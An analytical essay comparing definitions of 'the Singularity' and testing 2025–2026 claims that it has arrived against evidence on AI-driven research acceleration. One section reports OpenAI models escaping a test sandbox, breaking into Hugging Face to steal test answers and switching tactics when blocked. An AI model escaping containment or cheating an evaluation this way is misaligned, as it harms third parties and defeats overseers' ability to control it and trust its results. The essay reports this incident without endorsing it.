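A wiki page also reflects the views of the few people who edit it. In an earlier revision, someone removed a mention of Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had written a well-known warning about future technology, commenting that he was "not considered especially insightful in these parts". The posts that members file under the topic are more varied. The two highest-scoring posts are a 2024 notice of Vinge's death and Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. Alexander's essay is about population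 and economic growth, so it fits the acceleration definition, even though the site officially prefers another. A May 2026 post about the "live migration of consciousness" had a score of one.

### A process, an event or an outcome

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the word names a process or an event. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish asked on Twitter whether "singularity" was still a useful term. He had noticed that people discussing humanity's future used it less, although many of them still thought an intelligence explosion was likely. Ladish objected to the obvious replacement, "intelligence explosion", because it sounded like a process and he wanted a word for the outcome.

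Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he uses "singularity" to refer to "something more like an event". He traced the term to Vinge's observation that the arrival of superintelligence obscures our view of the future, but he still used "singularity" for the event and "post-singularity" for the time after it.

This doesn't quite give Ladish what he wanted, because the outcome is the world after the event. Suppose AI systems improve themselves from 2030 to 2032, surpass every human in 2031, and leave the world transformed from 2032 onwards. "Intelligence explosion" refers to the two years of improvement. In Soares's usage, the Singularity would presumably be the moment in 2031 when the systems surpass every human, and Ladish's outcome would be the post-singularity world.

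Soares still found the word useful, although his institute had dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013. His usage is close to the superhuman-mind definition, and he cites the horizon to explain where the name comes from. This supports the view that minds became more prominent in the word's meaning as other terms took over its other senses. However, this is an exchange between two people who know the same literature. It shows that some AI safety researchers use the word this way, but not how common the usage is among them or elsewhere.

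### Complaints about a lost meaning

In *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023), the blogger John Gordon states most clearly that the meaning changed. He describes the original singularity as technology improving technology in ever shorter cycles, until even the near future becomes unpredictable. Vinge then narrowed this to superhuman intelligence. Gordon considers both ideas useful, but thinks that after 2000 the word "went off the semantic rails" and came to mean a future where people upload their minds into simulated worlds, usually pleasant ones. He complains that this meaning contradicts the original idea of unpredictability and has "effectively taken over".

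Uploads are the clearest example of digital minds, so Gordon's complaint is the best evidence that the word's meaning shifted towards them. Some people surely did use "the Singularity" to mean uploading. The SF Encyclopedia mentions uploading in its definition, as one kind of technology that might accelerate into the unknown. But Gordon quotes nobody who defines the Singularity as uploading, and his dates don't fit well. Moravec was already writing about uploads in 1988, and the joke about the Rapture, which Gordon traces to a book by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow, appeared in MacLeod's 1998 novel. Two months after Gordon's post, Axios described the Singularity in terms of self-improving AI, so the uploading meaning had not taken over there.

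Others complained that the word's meaning had shifted in different directions. Danaylov quotes Michael Anissimov, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who thought people were diluting "a perfectly good concept". Anissimov's original definition was a greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, and it didn't include life extension, nanotechnology or flying cars. He believed the word was originally about minds and had come to mean technology in general, whereas Gordon believed general technology was the original meaning and uploads had replaced it. They disagree because Gordon starts from von Neumann and Anissimov starts, in effect, from Vinge.

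Eden complained in 2016 that films such as *The Terminator* had made the popular "singularity" synonymous with an uprising of malevolent robots. Eden also distinguished two serious uses that the press kept mixing up: the arrival of artificial superintelligence, usually as a threat to humanity, and the emergence of superintelligent posthumans who have overcome disease and ageing. By 2023, someone who had mostly met the second use could easily think the word meant a pleasant life in a computer, while a moviegoer could think it meant killer robots.

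The idea that the word split into coexisting uses fits these complaints best. If one new meaning had replaced the old one, people who disliked the change should agree on what the new meaning was. The idea that minds were part of the meaning from the start is nearly right if the history begins with Vinge and "minds" means superhuman intelligence. It is wrong if the history begins with Ulam's sentence, or if "minds" means things that have experiences. Vinge's 1993 description of computers that are "awake" comes closest to including experience, but it was only one of his four routes to the Singularity. Another was improving the human brain through biology, which could bring about the Singularity without any digital mind.

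### What word counts can show

Definitions and complaints can prove that a use exists, but only a count could show how common it is. Fast and Horvitz (2016) came close to making one in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016, and kept over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked which hopes and fears about AI it expressed. The list of hopes and fears included a good Singularity, such as one that brings immortality, and a bad one, such as one in which machines replace or kill people.

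The study found that coverage of AI rose sharply from 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level. But the study tracked opinions, so it can't show how the meaning of "singularity" changed. It also left out paragraphs about the Singularity that didn't mention AI or robots, such as one about the exponential fall in the cost of reading genomes. This would have made the word look more closely tied to machine minds than it was. The study also put merging with AI in a separate category from the Singularity, although Kurzweil treats the merger as part of it.

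The data were also sparse. Even loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years. One worker's vote was enough to put a paragraph in a category, and when Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one in five of the selected paragraphs did not belong. A few such mistakes could easily create or hide a trend in a rarer category.

Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words and phrases appear in books, has far more text. *The psychohistory of scientific evolution*, in Physics Today, describes a collection of eight million books, roughly 6% of all those printed between 1506 and 2008. But the tool "simply aggregates" the use of words or phrases, as a Google engineer explained in *The rise and fall and rise again of "now more than ever"* (McHugh-Johnson, 2020). It could show when "technological singularity" became common, but it would count Vinge's use and Kurzweil's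 as the same phrase. A search for "singularity" alone would be worse, because it would also count uses of the word in mathematics and in writing about black holes.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often each meaning is used, though it wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could take 100 random passages about the Singularity from each period and have readers mark the same five features as in the table. If half the passages from a period described the Singularity as requiring a superhuman mind, the sampling error would be about ten percentage points either way. That is small enough to detect a rise from 50% to 80%, which fifteen hand-picked definitions cannot reliably do. The result would still depend on which texts the researchers sampled. In newspapers, for example, a meaning might look new after researchers had already used it for years.

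Dictionaries give a rough idea of how far the word had spread. In February 2010 the lexicographer Jeff Prucher told a linguists' mailing list that he knew of Vinge's sense in only two dictionaries, his own dictionary of science fiction and Wiktionary. The *Oxford English Dictionary* didn't have it. Prucher said he hadn't checked everything, but the sense was evidently still a specialist one five years after Kurzweil's book. Claims about what "people" meant by the Singularity before then mostly concern a few communities of enthusiasts and their critics.

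Historians can distinguish meanings that a word count would lump together, but they also choose which texts to read. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on artificial superintelligence, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later). Taillandier found three partly conflicting visions of the posthuman future, called Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They draw on different political ideas, including the freedom of individuals to remake themselves and the ability of markets to organize knowledge. The three visions are not definitions of the Singularity, but they fit a history in which several ideas developed side by side.

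A second essay by Taillandier, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, covers visions from utopia to catastrophe. That range suggests another reason people might think the word's meaning changed. Someone who associated the Singularity with immortality in 2005 and with extinction in 2023 could have kept the same definition, the creation of a superhuman mind, and changed only their opinion of what would follow.

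Fisher and Severini say the Singularity movement has fallen out of fashion, but they think it still shapes how many technical experts and futurists imagine AGI. They doubt that writers who avoid the movement's language have given up its assumptions, and cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example. If they are right, the word could become much rarer while just as many people expect the event it used to name.

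## Do the definitions pick out the same moment, and has it come?

In one possible future, AI systems take over all AI research in year 3 and surpass people at every mental task in year 6. In year 12, most people accept that one particular system is conscious, and in year 15, world output starts to double every year. The five definitions would give different dates for the Singularity, even though everyone agrees on what happened.

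The Singularity begins in year 3 under the explosion definition, provided that each improvement in the artificial researchers speeds up the next. It comes in year 6 under the superhuman-mind definition, or earlier if the mind doesn't have to surpass humans at every mental task. The horizon definition also gives about year 6, because it requires smarter minds to be driving events. The acceleration definition gives year 15 if output is the measure of progress. The digital-minds definition gives year 12 only if the system became conscious when people accepted that it was. It might have been conscious since year 5, or most people might be wrong that it is conscious.

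In year 10, three historians could agree on every event, yet one could write that the Singularity began seven years ago, another that it happened four years ago, and the third that it was still to come. In a fast takeoff that lasted fifteen weeks instead of fifteen years, the earliest and latest dates would be only twelve weeks apart.

### Histories that satisfy only some of the definitions

Suppose engineers copy the brains of a few volunteers, and the copies are conscious, but each one costs millions of dollars a year to run and thinks no faster than the original. Nobody finds a cheaper method, and the world economy keeps growing at about 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. Digital minds would then exist without any of the other changes that people associate with the Singularity.

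Suppose AI improves itself from human level to superintelligence within a year and rebuilds the world's industry, but conscious experience requires living tissue. This would be the Singularity on every definition except the digital-minds one. Without a test for experience, people could not tell whether the machines had feelings.

A different combination could arise if a treaty banned all work on better AI, but companies ran billions of copies of an existing system that was about as able as an ordinary engineer and felt nothing. If the copies invented medicines, batteries and factory robots so quickly that output doubled every year, technical progress would be extremely steep, even though no machine improved itself or was smarter than a person.

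Or a government could build one superhuman machine, give it a goal that everyone understands, use it to check tax returns, and never build another.

| Invented history | Horizon | Explosion | Acceleration | Superhuman mind | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fifteen years above | about year 6 | year 3 | year 15 | year 6 | year 12, if people are right |
| Expensive conscious uploads | never | never | never | never | yes |
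| An explosion without experience | yes | yes | yes | yes | never |
| A treaty against better AI | never | never | yes | never | never |
| One superhuman tax inspector | never | never | never | yes | never |

The definitions are therefore mostly independent. The exception is the horizon definition, which requires minds smarter than people, so the horizon cannot come before such a mind exists.

### What the declarations need in order to be true

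Most of the technology executives who announced the Singularity in 2025 and 2026 didn't define it. One way to test their claims is to ask which definition would make each one true.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He also wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so he didn't think anyone had built it yet. He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but said this was different from a system updating its own code completely autonomously. He also treated the future as at least partly predictable. He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world to arrive perhaps in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

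The acceleration definition fits the essay best, since Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" and says the Singularity happens bit by bit. That definition makes his claim hard to refute but not very informative. His remark that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind would have been just as true in 1990. A smooth curve is also hard to reconcile with his opening, because it has no event horizon to pass and no moment when a takeoff starts.

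Altman's second declaration got far more attention. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the *Relentless* podcast, in an episode released on 25 July 2026. Two reports on 27 July defined the term differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took the Singularity to be the point where AI can improve itself, while *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described it as AI that surpasses humans. Evidence about how OpenAI does its research would support the claim under the first definition, but the second would require comparing AI with people. "In the singularity" suggests a period rather than an event, so ABC News' definition, the intelligence explosion, fits better, though it would mean that the explosion has already begun.

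Musk made the claim before Altman did. Fair Observer quotes a January 2026 post that called 2026 "the year of Singularity", and on 22 July Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, traces similar remarks by Musk back to 2017. Hardly anyone thinks that a superhuman mind or an intelligence explosion existed in 2017, so all of these remarks could be true only under the acceleration definition.

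Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful, saying after a Google conference in May 2026 that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that he described the progress of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) as a dress rehearsal. His claim needs a definition in which the singularity is a point that people have yet to reach, such as the superhuman-mind or explosion definition. It doesn't work with a plain exponential, which has no such point. His remark is also a forecast, so no measurement of today's AI could fully confirm it.

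Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the Singularity and of AI gaining consciousness as speculative and "made up". The two statements are consistent, because AGI only has to match human abilities. Nobody has shown that any AI system feels anything, so Huang's dismissal is most persuasive against the digital-minds definition. It is least persuasive against the explosion definition, because researchers have since measured how much AI is speeding up AI research.

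### The replies of July and August

Asked whether the Singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied, "No, and nor does Altman" (TechCentral, 2026). Russell pointed out that Altman expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good argument if Altman meant the explosion definition, since AI research can hardly be in a runaway loop if AI does little of it. It does not count against the claim that progress is on a steep curve.

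Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected that second claim as a definition: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He told Popular Science that the singularity means machines take over science and engineering, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. He also said that experts in his field no longer know what the state of the art is. If so, one of his two conditions was already close to true for AI research. But experts can fall behind just because too many people are publishing, even if machines do none of the research.

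Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), argue that the term has a precise meaning, which they attribute to Vinge's 1993 paper. They define it as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts improving itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. This is narrower than what Vinge wrote, since one of his four routes to the Singularity was improving human brains. Riemer and Peter draw two clear tests from their definition and say current AI fails both.

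Their first objection is that a language model cannot make itself smarter. Training fixes the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. The model doesn't learn while it runs, so making a smarter one takes another training run with new data and tens of thousands of chips. This is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because Good's machine designs a better machine and doesn't have to rewrite itself. If a model with fixed weights did all the work of building the next model, which then built a third, that would be the process Good described. Riemer and Peter have a better argument when they say that people still start and direct every one of these improvements.

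Their second objection is that humans and machines are not on "a single ladder" of intelligence, so it makes no sense to ask which is higher. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and does very badly at others that any child can do. This is a fair reason to reject the claim that AI has surpassed people overall. The objection would no longer matter in year 6 of the invented history, when AI would be ahead of people at every task anyone could name. An intelligence explosion could start sooner, because it requires AI to be good at AI research, not at everything a child can do.

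Bostrom agreed that something was missing. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. He said using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Much of what makes a researcher useful comes from months on a project, so lacking this ability seriously limits how far these systems can replace people. It need not stop recursive self-improvement altogether, since a company can train the next model on what it has learned.

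He also compared the Singularity to crossing a black hole's event horizon, which a traveller can do without noticing. If the comparison is right, neither Altman's feeling that "this is the moment" nor the fact that daily life still looks normal is evidence of whether the moment has come.

### The Hugging Face breach

James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, was the only one of Business Insider's experts who agreed with Altman. He cited a security incident as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models found an unknown flaw, escaped from the sealed test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted about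 17,600 actions over several days, and the models repeatedly changed tactics when blocked.

This was a real loss of control over two models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agent as the source only days later, according to TechCentral. But none of the five definitions includes this kind of loss of control. The closest is the 2026 Wikipedia definition, in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control. OpenAI could still shut the models down, and it then paused some of its training work while it improved security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). So people had lost control of two models for a few days but could still slow the growth of the technology.

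Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, thought the incident met half of the requirement. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the sandbox would be part of the Singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models kept pursuing the test score that people had given them as a goal. Jackson's second condition is reasonable for someone worried about machines turning against people, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require it, because machines could build better machines on their owners' instructions.

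Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was the most thorough critic because he tested several definitions. He argued that technology hasn't passed beyond human control, because people can still switch it off. The merger of people and computers that Kurzweil expects hasn't happened, and Marcus doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used a bet he had made 18 months earlier. It listed ten things an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current AI could do at most two. He also pointed out that some companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again.

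The rehiring is good evidence against the lasting unemployment that Vinge suggested as a symptom of the Singularity. It is weaker evidence about the Singularity itself, since an AI could speed up research at a few laboratories long before it could replace an ordinary company's customer service staff. Marcus leaves out the explosion definition, because he tests whether the machine at the end of Good's argument exists but not whether the process that would produce it has begun. Most of the evidence since his essay is about that process.

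### AI's share of AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

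Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

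Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing it would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic as saying that the report "is missing too much".

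If METR's estimate is right, AI speeds up the making of better AI, which is the first requirement of the explosion definition. The definition also requires each gain to speed the next. On a graph of Anthropic's scores, the line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. If it then stayed straight, this would be the one-time jump Hanson expected from better tools, whereas in an explosion it would keep getting steeper. There are hints of that, because an earlier estimate of the change in slope, made without the newest internal models, was about 1.7 times instead of 1.9, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

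The staff's own estimates rose faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. They may well be exaggerating, but a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't speed up, all the work together would take about half as long. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident.

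OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. The company's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about a sixth faster. The two figures use different versions of the index and different starting dates, so the comparison doesn't refute METR, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

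OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could finish on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. By October each researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

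Who had the ideas matters more than the number of agent hours, which measures effort rather than discoveries. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers in charge of the main stage of training credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited some key insights to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Another said his or her own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

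These figures help settle a dispute that TechCentral reported in August. Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African technology investor, argued that the Singularity had begun because the next version of Claude would be "designed and written by" Claude, with people playing only a marginal part. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, accepted self-improvement as the test but doubted that AI had passed it. The autumn evidence favours Rosman. METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Russell's argument has also held up fairly well, although it is now somewhat less clear that AI cannot choose directions or have ideas, two limits his fellow critics liked to cite.

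### Release dates and task lengths

In July, people often cited the shrinking gaps between new models as evidence of acceleration. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, and 73 to the one after that. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many releases would have fitted into about the next seven weeks. But the gap levelled off, averaging about 60 days in 2026. OpenAI's autumn releases, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, were also about two months apart.

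Release dates are poor evidence in either direction, because companies choose when to release a model and what to call it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI planned to release a GPT-6.1 Astra in the weeks in between but withdrew it because of alignment failures. If OpenAI had released it, the gaps would have looked much shorter, even though OpenAI could build the same models either way. METR's report also mentions three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October.

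The length of the tasks that AI can finish is a better measure. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to about 12 hours for the best public models in early 2026, doubling about every three months. The figure has become harder to trust as it has grown. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's range for the 12-hour estimate as 5 to 61 hours, and the horizon for 80% success was about an hour and a half. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR also acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the test is running out of hard tasks.

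Ordinary work seems to be harder for AI than METR's test tasks. OpenAI's October figures imply that its agents reached a 50% success rate on tasks of two or three hours, several months after METR measured 12 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, while real research is messier. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Even so, Naam is probably right that the 12-hour figure is a better measure of performance on well-defined tasks than on research.

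All of these measures show rapid progress, which is enough to meet Altman's relaxed version of the acceleration definition. But they don't come close to year 15 of the invented history, and world output still takes decades to double.

### Superhuman results and uneven abilities

The autumn's best evidence that the superhuman-mind definition has been met came from mathematics. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. This work seems clearly to meet the loosest standard, on which a mind is greater than human if it outdoes people at one important ability.

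The event hasn't happened by Vinge's strict 2010 standard, which covers every intellectual and creative ability. In the same post, Mowshowitz writes that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. An agent that fails three times out of four at a job OpenAI's engineers do for a living also doesn't surpass people at every mental task. The threshold problem has therefore become practical, because people who agree about every result from 2026 can still disagree about whether a greater-than-human mind exists.

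Whether the digital-minds definition has been met is no clearer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that we don't know whether the company's models are conscious. Anthropic later found that Claude had developed a kind of internal workspace during training without anyone designing it, but cautioned that this was not evidence of consciousness. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected to Altman's declaration, arguing that AI systems "do not want anything". If he is right, that counts against calling them digital minds, but it doesn't affect the other definitions. None of the executives' declarations depended on machines having experiences.

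### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones that closely match years 3 and 6 of the invented history: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do all white-collar work. The group moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and changed them little in its summer *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

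Then METR's report appeared. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of 10 November, in which everyone in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. One member, Eli Lifland, had previously expected this milestone around 2030. The group put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wrote, "It seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all."

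Kokotajlo's sentence is in the future tense. So more than three months after Altman said we were in the Singularity, some of the people most worried about an intelligence explosion did not think it had fully arrived. Mowshowitz points out that the boundary is vague because recursive self-improvement won't start at a precise moment. He thinks it is still useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun, with people increasingly out of the loop and progress likely to keep accelerating.

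The new forecast depends heavily on one partly secret report about one company. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is still March 2028, and even that may be optimistic if Naam is right about the gap between tests and real work.

The forecasters' record also bears on the horizon definition. Lifland calculated that, if METR's estimate was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. An error of five months is impressively small for a prediction from 2025, and Altman's forecast that AI would find new insights in 2026 has come true. But Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to benchmark trends speeding up as much as they did. People can evidently foresee some of what AI will do and still make large mistakes about the pace. The horizon definition also requires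 smarter minds to be driving events, but at OpenAI people still set the priorities and decide what to release.

If the AI Futures Project is right, AI may go from automating AI research to beating experts at nearly everything in only months, rather than the three years it took in the invented history. The explosion, superhuman-mind and horizon definitions would then give almost the same date. World output would probably take longer to start doubling every year, because building factories takes time. An AI that could do all white-collar work might still feel nothing, so the forecast doesn't date the arrival of digital minds.

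## What difference the definition makes to debate

Two people could accept every date in the AI Futures Project's forecast and still argue about whether the Singularity will come in 2027, because one means an intelligence explosion and the other means conscious machines. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute, a disagreement only about what a word means.

### Banning the word

The best-known example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The answer is yes if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but no if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people see the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

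Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the expression.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than words. If there isn't, it was almost certainly verbal.

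Roughly, disagreement over the new sentence is part of the old dispute if reasonable people who agreed on whether the new sentence is true would then agree on whether the old one is.

Suppose Anna says, "There will be no Singularity before 2040," and Ben says there will. When they stop using the word, they find that both expect AI to surpass the best humans at every mental task by 2035. Both also expect the world economy to grow by 6% a year until 2040, doubling about every twelve years. They disagreed only because they define the word differently. Ben uses the superhuman-mind definition, while Anna uses the acceleration definition and thinks the steep stretch starts when output doubles every year.

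Ben then meets Clara, who also says, "There will be no Singularity before 2040." She means the same thing by the word as Ben, but she thinks a shortage of computing power will hold AI research back, and that people will still be better than AI at designing experiments in 2040. If they stop using the word, they still disagree about whether AI will surpass the best humans at every mental task by then. They could look for evidence, such as how much AI research slows down when a laboratory has fewer chips. Anna said the same sentence as Clara, so nobody could tell from the sentence alone whether the dispute was verbal. Chalmers makes the general point that whether a dispute is verbal depends on what else the two people agree on.

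Some of the arguments of 2026 pass the test. For example, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports a disagreement between Sidley and Rosman. They could still argue about whether AI was improving itself without using the word "singularity".

People can also seem to agree because they use the same word for different things. David agrees with Anna that there will be no Singularity before 2040, but because he thinks no computer can feel anything. He expects AI to take over AI research in 2028. In September 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec and others who worked on the relevant technologies shared his belief in a "Strong Singularity", and Hanson asked whether it was clear that they meant the same thing by it. Such agreement is harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people who seem to agree have little reason to ask each other what they mean.

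Ben and Clara may have to repeat the test with "surpass the best humans at every mental task" banned as well, because that phrase is vague too. Chalmers allows this, but warns that people can run out of substitutes for the banned words. If a language had only one moral term, "good", banning it could leave its speakers unable to state a real moral disagreement. "Experience" may be a similar case. Suppose Ben thinks an AI feels pain, Clara thinks it doesn't, and they agree about everything it does. If they ban "feel", "conscious" and "experience", they may be unable to state their disagreement, but that wouldn't show that they disagree only about a word.

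### An argument that changes its meaning

Mixed definitions can also make a bad argument look good:

1. Artificial minds have arrived.
2. The arrival of artificial minds is the Singularity.
3. The Singularity is an intelligence explosion.
4. So an intelligence explosion is under way.

The meaning of "Singularity" changes from the digital-minds definition in the second line to the explosion definition in the third. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label in such cases. If Singularity₁ is the arrival of artificial minds and Singularity₂ is an intelligence explosion, the first two lines show only that Singularity₁ has happened, and the third is only about Singularity₂. The argument needs another premise, that Singularity₁ never happens without Singularity₂. This empirical claim would be false if the first digital minds were a few expensive uploads that thought no faster than people.

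Whether the "artificial minds" in the first line have arrived depends on what the term means. Programs that can hold a conversation and solve problems clearly exist, but nobody knows whether any program has experiences.

The same confusion can make people complacent. Slow progress in AI research is no evidence about whether an existing model can suffer. But someone who sees no intelligence explosion might conclude that the Singularity hasn't come, that there are therefore no digital minds, and that there is no need to worry about how companies treat their models.

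The meaning usually changes as a claim passes from one writer to another, rather than within a single argument. A week after Altman wrote that we were "past the event horizon", Fortune (2025) reported this as the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself", although the original image is about what outsiders can see. VICE's *What Is 'The Singularity' and Should You Be Afraid?* handles this better by explaining the Singularity as the point when AI becomes smarter than humans, and saying only that AI "could" then cause change too fast for people to predict.

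### What people watch and what they try to control

Someone who defines the Singularity as an intelligence explosion will want to know how much AI research is done by AI, and whether each gain speeds up the next. In November 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith reported in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion) that nearly every AI safety discussion he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

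He summarizes the evidence on each side. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each further unit of progress required more resources, and their economic model suggested that ideas in AI research were getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

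If further AI progress needs ever more chips and money, governments could slow it by limiting the supply of chips. But if software can improve quickly on existing chips, they would have to restrict the research itself, which is much harder to monitor.

Smith increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have. One reason to share his doubt is that AI can be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Models broke into Hugging Face while people were still directing AI research, so a regulator who watched only the speed of research could have missed the problem.

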